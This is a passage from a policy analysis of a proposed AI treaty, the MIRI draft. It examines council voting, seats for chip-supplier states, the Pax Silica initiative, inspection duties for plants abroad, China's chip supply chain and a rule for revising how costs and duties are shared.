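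These methods can be combined into a workable division. States would bear their own routine compliance costs, a small levy would fund the inspectorate, and a larger levy would compensate for lost sales. Governments would still need a reserve for years when chip sales fell, and the fairest way to fund it is for each to contribute according to its ability to pay.

### Who would vote under the MIRI draft

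The MIRI draft starts with two voters, the United States and China. They make up the Executive Council, set its budget and pay for it. Under the UN scale of assessments, the United States would pay 52% of the budget and China 48%. The council needs consensus for any decision it initiates, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

| Council decision | Who must agree | States it would affect most |
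|---|---|---|
| Allow the transfer of a chipmaking machine | United States and China | Netherlands and Japan |
| Limit the world's yearly output of AI chips | United States and China | Taiwan and South Korea |
| Approve a challenge inspection of a chip plant | United States and China | Taiwan and South Korea |
| Adopt the budget | United States and China | United States and China |

The two council members would therefore pay for the inspectors, while four states without a vote would lose sales or have to open their factories to inspection because of the council's decisions. South Korea could not vote against a limit on AI chips that left half its memory-making capacity unused. The council may invite other parties to join a debate and see sensitive information, but they cannot vote.

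Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond faster because fewer members have to agree. They also leave room for more members, and expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join. That description fits all four of the other supplier states, but the draft gives them no right to a seat. They would have to bargain for one before signing, while they could still withhold their cooperation.

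### The case for and against supplier seats

The main argument for supplier seats is that the council would depend on these states to carry out its decisions. A Dutch official could more easily defend a limit on machine sales at home if he or she had helped to set it than if Washington and Beijing had set it alone. Supplier states would also know useful details, such as how long a factory can run without a particular part. And they could object if the United States and China traded favours, such as approving machines for each other's factories while refusing them to South Korea.

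Nuclear inspection offers a precedent for giving states a say partly because they supply an input. Scher and colleagues model their council on the board of governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees inspections. But that board now has 35 members, and the agency's original statute of 1956 reserved two seats for a group of smaller states that produced nuclear raw materials such as uranium.

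The strongest argument against adding members is that each new veto makes agreement less likely. Suppose each member has a 90% chance of supporting a sensible proposal, independently of the others. The chance that all members support it is 81% with two members but only 53% with six. In an emergency, this lower chance of agreement could matter more than fairness.

Supplier states would also have commercial interests to protect. Japan might oppose a limit on photoresist because it would hurt Japanese companies, and South Korea might vote to restrict Micron, which competes with its own memory makers. China would object that all four supplier states have close security ties with the United States, and that it could lose by five votes to one in a council that decided by majority. It would also resist giving Taiwan a seat that implied statehood, although it might accept a seat for a "chip-producing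 entity".

A limited vote would meet most of these objections. Decisions on machines, output and chip plants could require the agreement of the United States, China and any three of the four other supplier states. If each state had the same 90% chance of agreeing, a proposal would pass 77% of the time, close to the 81% when only two members vote. None of the four could block a decision alone to protect one company, and China would keep its veto. Two American allies could block a decision together, but this would add little to American power because the United States already has a veto. The four would have no vote on matters such as AI training limits, where making chips or equipment gives them no special claim.

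Urgent measures could take effect before the vote. The draft already lets the head of the technical body change some limits at once when waiting would be dangerous, and the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The same procedure could cover a sudden halt to shipments.

The treaty should not make votes depend on payment alone. If it did, the Netherlands could give up billions of euros in sales and still have less say than a state that made a modest payment. A rule that took votes away for late payment would also be hard to enforce in a council of two, since suspending the United States would leave China to decide alone. The inspectorate could instead charge interest and stop issuing serial numbers to designers that had not paid the levy.

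### Pax Silica

The supplier states already cooperate through Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. It covers minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and data centres. Its aims are to reduce dependence on vulnerable sources and expand production in trusted countries. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The declaration is non-binding (Tom's Hardware, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*).

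The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign until 23 June 2026, the same day as the European Commission. On the same trip to Washington, its trade minister lobbied against the MATCH Act. Joining the initiative did not settle which machines ASML could sell, or who would bear the loss if it had to stop selling them. Taiwan has still only endorsed the declaration, in its joint statement with the United States of 27 January 2026. According to the Stimson Center, American officials have hinted that Taiwan may sign later.

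In November ten members signed a further document, the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories included the United States, Japan and South Korea, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). They proposed five working groups, including one on technology security, but did not settle how they would carry out their commitments (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The State Department had announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but that money is meant for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, not for compensating companies that refuse a sale.

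None of this divides safety duties among the supplier states. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the original declaration as a statement of intent that creates no new instruments between states. The declaration does not assign inspections to Taiwan or memory accounts to South Korea. Its purpose also differs from a safety treaty's. Members want to make more AI chips in countries they trust, whereas the MIRI draft would let the council limit the total. Pax Silica could therefore achieve its supply aims without preventing a dangerous model from being trained in a trusted country.

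China is outside Pax Silica. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. That description obviously serves China's interests, but China would need access to the records and a say in the rules before it could rely on Pax Silica to limit American chips.

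One project could still be useful to a treaty. The State Department plans to test a system in Panama that checks the origin of chips and other cargo and speeds vetted shipments through customs, according to Taiwan Sun's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama*. Inspectors could add each chip's serial number to the system's records and compare those records with the packaging plant's reports. They would need to receive the data directly, because if only American officials could read it, other parties could not check American shipments.

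## Plants abroad, new producers and revision

TSMC makes chips in Arizona, SK hynix makes memory in China, and Micron makes most of its memory outside the United States. A treaty has to place the duties for such plants on the host state, where the plant stands, or on the home state, where its owner is headquartered. It also has to allow for change, because companies are building plants in new places and China is building its own supply chain.

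### Host state or home state

Only American officials can open TSMC's plant in Phoenix to inspectors, order it to stop or prosecute its managers, so Taiwan would have no legal power to carry out a duty to inspect it. But a rule that gave duties only to the host state would miss the records at TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu. Customers place orders with the company, which decides where to make the dies, so officials in Arizona might see only part of a suspicious order.

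The Korean plants in China are harder to cover. SK hynix makes memory chips in Wuxi and Samsung makes them in Xi'an, according to heise online's *Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix*. SK hynix also makes NAND, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, in Dalian. None of these plants makes HBM, but the Wuxi plant makes DRAM, which HBM makers stack. If China stayed outside the treaty, a host-state rule would leave nobody responsible for checking whether Wuxi's dies were going to a Chinese HBM maker. South Korea could not send inspectors to the plant, but it could make SK hynix account for the plant's output.

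A home-state rule has a different weakness, because plants can change owners. SK hynix agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's Dalian plant and completed the purchase in 2025. Under a pure home-state rule, responsibility for the plant would have passed from the United States to South Korea, even though its equipment stayed in place.

American law uses both ownership and location as tests. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department required licences for advanced AI chips sold to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Closes Loophole That Allowed Advanced AI Chips to Reach Chinese Firms* (2026). The MATCH Act would also depend largely on ownership, but existing controls on equipment for foreign-owned plants in China depend mainly on where the plants are.

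Planned Korean plants in the United States would affect treaty duties less than one might expect from the amounts invested. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that SK hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to invest about $45 billion in two plants in Marcy, New York. These would make NAND, which is used in storage drives and not in AI chips, so South Korea's HBM duties would not change. A smaller project in Indiana, worth almost $3.9 billion, would have more effect because SK hynix intends to assemble HBM there from 2028, using memory dies from South Korea. The United States would then count the finished stacks, and South Korea would count the dies it had sent.

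### American permissions for Korean plants in China

When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it gave Samsung and SK hynix a waiver for their Chinese plants. A year later, after working with the South Korean government, it extended the arrangement by changing the plants' "validated end-user" status, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Suppliers could then send most American equipment to the plants indefinitely without applying for licences.

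The Trump administration announced the end of this arrangement on 29 August 2025. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that no American-owned plant in China had the same privilege. It intended to license what the foreign-owned plants needed to keep running, but nothing that would expand capacity or upgrade technology. The change took effect on 31 December, and the bureau expected it to produce about 1,000 extra licence applications a year, according to its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). Even shipments from the plants' own parent companies may now need licences, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff in *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

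Just before the deadline, the United States approved shipments to Samsung and SK hynix for 2026 only, according to SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025). Both companies must now apply every year, and in early November 2026 SK hynix was still negotiating its permits for 2027.

SK hynix also wants to install machines in an empty cleanroom at Dalian and use the profits to help pay for the New York plants. The Commerce Department has held up the licences without formally refusing them. The company argues that it is only filling an existing building, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*. That argument would fail under a treaty that measured capacity in wafers per hour, because the plant would make more wafers. Samsung and SK hynix also plan to spend more on upgrading existing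 lines through 2027, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*. Upgrades are a harder case because a new machine that replaces a worn-out one is often faster as well.

Yearly licences let the US government bargain for investment in New York, and such bargaining is a poor basis for a safety duty. A treaty should instead guarantee replacement machines and parts to any foreign-owned plant for as long as it passes inspection.

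### How the two states could share the work

The host state should admit inspectors, count wafers, dies and memory stacks, and halt production when the treaty requires it. The home state should make the company disclose its orders and add up the accounts of all its plants. It should also license the masks, unfinished dies and technology that headquarters sends abroad.

Suppose TSMC's headquarters records show 50,000 finished wafers of registered AI designs in a quarter. Taiwan's inspectors count 36,000 and Arizona's count 12,000. The other 2,000 wafers would make about 42,500 chips at the die count and yields in the earlier Taiwan example. Neither state could have noticed the gap from its own count.

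If the host state is outside the treaty, the home state should require the company to ask the host to allow inspections. If the host refuses, the plant should count as undeclared, and the supplier states should stop sending it anything that would help it make AI chips. An ordinary memory plant, such as SK hynix's in Wuxi, could continue under a lighter check, in which the company matched the wafers it made there against the products it sold.

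### How far production has moved

Nearly all the key steps still take place in Taiwan and South Korea. The shares in the table are upper limits, because the published figures are for companies or for Taiwan alone.

| Input | Share made outside Taiwan and South Korea | Planned additions elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | At most about 10% (Stimson Center, May 2026) | TSMC in Arizona and Japan, Rapidus in Japan |
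| Advanced packaging | At most about 10% (Akimitsu, August 2026) | TSMC in Arizona |
| HBM | Less than 18%, Micron's revenue share (Counterpoint Research, second quarter of 2026) | SK hynix in Indiana |

TSMC's first Arizona plant has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Builders finished the second plant in 2025, but TSMC does not expect to make 3-nanometre chips there in volume until the second half of 2027. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company was due to start moving equipment into the second plant in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. The third plant should make 2-nanometre chips by the end of the decade. A treaty body that watched equipment deliveries would therefore have roughly a year's notice of new production.

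TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion but is also building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In April 2025, before the latest increase, the company expected Arizona to hold about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below once all its plants there were complete. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. Taiwan has called moving 40% of its chip capacity "impossible", but the American goal requires a far smaller shift.

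Making dies in Arizona also does little to reduce Taiwan's power to cut off the supply of AI chips as long as most packaging is done in Taiwan. TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026. Until it opens, dies made in Phoenix that need CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, have to cross the Pacific to be made into AI chips.

Japan is trying to create a new producer of leading-edge chips, Rapidus, and its government has put 2.6 trillion yen into the company, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). In July 2026 Rapidus had one factory, in Hokkaido, and a working 2-nanometre prototype transistor, but no committed volume customer (James, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, 2026). In November, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported trouble with SRAM, the fast memory cells inside a processor.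 TSMC, by comparison, reported in July that close to 90% of its SRAM test chips worked on a process due for volume production in 2028.

Rapidus will not discuss its research, but says it will still start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028 (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). Only its standard chips, for cars and robots, will meet that date. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Nikkei report that the version for AI data centres will come in April 2028 at the earliest. Japan's share of AI chip fabrication is therefore unlikely to justify new duties before the end of the decade.

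### China's own supply chain

China can already make AI chips without the supplier states' consent, though in much smaller numbers and with foreign machines. SMIC prints advanced logic by running wafers through immersion machines several times. In December 2025 TechInsights found that SMIC's newest process improved on its 7-nanometre generation but was still less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. CNAS judged in April 2026 that China "still cannot produce advanced chips at scale".

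Estimates of Huawei's output differ. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C processors in 2026, roughly twice its output for 2025. Kessler had reason to present the controls as effective, and Bloomberg's figure for 2026 was a plan, not a count of finished chips. The estimates are even harder to compare because Huawei has a stock of TSMC dies, and chips assembled in China from those dies don't show what SMIC can make.

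Memory may limit China more than logic does. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Huawei's 910C processor uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for 250,000 processors. Making 600,000 would take 4.8 million stacks, and stockpiled or smuggled Korean memory would have to make up the difference. Huawei has also announced memory of its own design. Its Ascend 950DT, planned for the end of 2026, is meant to have a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second, half that of Nvidia's B300.

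Chinese tools for etching and depositing layers are at or near the level that advanced chips require, according to ChinaTalk, although factories might struggle to get enough of them. Lithography is much further behind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the Chinese government wanted its EUV prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but that people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

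### How an outside producer weakens a joint refusal

Suppose the parties to a treaty make 10 million AI chips a year and an outside producer makes 500,000. If the parties stopped production completely, they would remove 95% of world output. If the outsider's output grew to 3 million, the same halt would remove only 77%.

Partial restraint would also cost the parties more for each chip it keeps from an excluded buyer. Suppose they give up $10,000 of profit on each chip they refuse to sell. If an outsider replaces a fraction r of those chips, the parties lose $10,000 ÷ (1 − r) of profit for each chip the buyer actually goes without.

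| Share replaced | Chips prevented | Cost per chip prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| 30% | 700,000 | about $14,300 |
| 80% | 200,000 | $50,000 |

The cost also depends on how powerful the substitute chips are. If the outsider's chips were half as powerful as the originals, replacing 80% of the chips would replace only 40% of the computing power. Preventing one original chip's worth of computing power would then cost about $16,700.

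Supplier states become more tempted to leave the treaty as its cost to them rises. A Dutch or Korean government would find the treaty hard to defend at home if its companies lost sales while the buyer obtained chips anyway. The surest remedy is to bring the outside producer into the treaty, which is one reason the MIRI draft gives China a seat on the Executive Council from the start.

### Whether controls speed up substitution

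ASML argues that cutting China off would speed up the development of Chinese equipment and so defeat its own purpose (快科技, *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML*, 2026). This is plausible because a Chinese factory that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to test a worse domestic one. If it can't, the domestic toolmaker gains a customer, revenue and practice, while foreign toolmakers lose money they could have spent on staying ahead. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed American controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% (葉, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 2026).

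Supporters of controls reply that China would build its own industry anyway. CNAS notes that China set this goal in 2015, before the main controls, and has since spent tens of billions of dollars with limited success. It also concedes that the controls have intensified the effort, so the disagreement is over whether they slow Chinese production more than they speed it up.

The effect of a refusal probably differs by machine. Chinese etching and deposition tools are nearly good enough, so a refusal to sell those is likely to shift the market to local companies within a few years. For lithography, a refusal should cause a real delay. According to ChinaTalk, losing the use of ASML's machines might end advanced chipmaking in China "for some years".

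The timing of a refusal also matters, because suppliers have this power only while the buyer depends on them. Suppose China would need foreign lithography until 2036 if sales continued, but only until 2032 if they stopped in 2027. Refusing in 2027 would restrain China for five years and leave the suppliers with no influence after that. Continuing sales until 2032 would preserve some influence, but China would have bought machines for five more years. A government that expects the greatest danger from AI before 2032 should prefer an early refusal. One that wants a treaty to last for decades has more reason to offer China machines in return for inspections.

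### A rule for revising the division

All of these changes would eventually make a fixed division unfair or ineffective. For example, if South Korea's share of HBM fell from 80% to 50% and American producers gained the difference, its share of the duties under the Shapley value would fall from 16% to 10%. The following rule is a proposal, and negotiators could reasonably choose other thresholds.

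| What to track | How often | What would trigger a new division |
|---|---|---|
| Each state's share of AI logic dies, packages and HBM stacks, by location of plant | Every quarter | A change of 10 percentage points that lasts four quarters |
| Machines arriving at new plants | Every quarter | Nothing, but it gives early warning |
| Possible replacements for an indispensable input | Every year | Another state becomes able to meet a fifth of demand |
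| Computing power of AI chips made outside the treaty | Every year | It reaches a tenth of the parties' output |

The treaty's registers would supply the first two sets of figures. To measure production outside the treaty, inspectors would have to combine trade data, examinations of chips bought on the market and estimates of how many wafers the known machines could print.

The recent contest between SK hynix and Samsung would not have triggered a revision under a ten-point threshold, because South Korea's total share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) barely moved. Changes in component prices should affect only what each state pays.

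The concentration index would be a poor trigger for revising the division of duties, because even five states with equal shares would score 2,000, which is above the US threshold for high concentration. By the time packaging fell below that threshold, the original division would have been out of date for years.

Even without a trigger, the parties should recalculate the percentages every three years, when the United Nations also revises its scale of contributions. The Montreal Protocol shows how to do this without renegotiating the treaty. Its parties review the science at least every four years and can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. The new limits bind every party without further ratification, but adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment. An AI treaty could treat new percentages like tighter limits and require formal amendments only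 for new kinds of duty.

A state might also encourage companies to move production in order to shed duties. Nothing suggests that this is the motive today. American tariffs and subsidies are drawing plants out of Taiwan, and many Taiwanese want to keep them because they give the United States a reason to protect the island. A treaty could still create the motive, so four safeguards are worth including:

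1. A new plant in a party's territory comes under inspection before it makes its first AI chip or HBM stack, and the old plant's duties continue until it stops production.
2. If a company moves production to a state outside the treaty, the home state's share of the costs stays the same until the host accepts inspection.
3. If a company sells a plant, the old home state remains responsible for it until the new one formally takes over.
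4. If production moves between parties, inspection moves with it at once, but cost shares change only at the next revision.

Suppose SK hynix moved a tenth of the world's HBM production from South Korea to a country that refused inspectors. South Korea would keep paying as if the production had not moved, and the other suppliers would withhold machines from the new plant. If the production went to Indiana instead, American inspectors would start counting there immediately, and South Korea's costs would fall at the next revision. Nobody would have to prove why the company had moved production.
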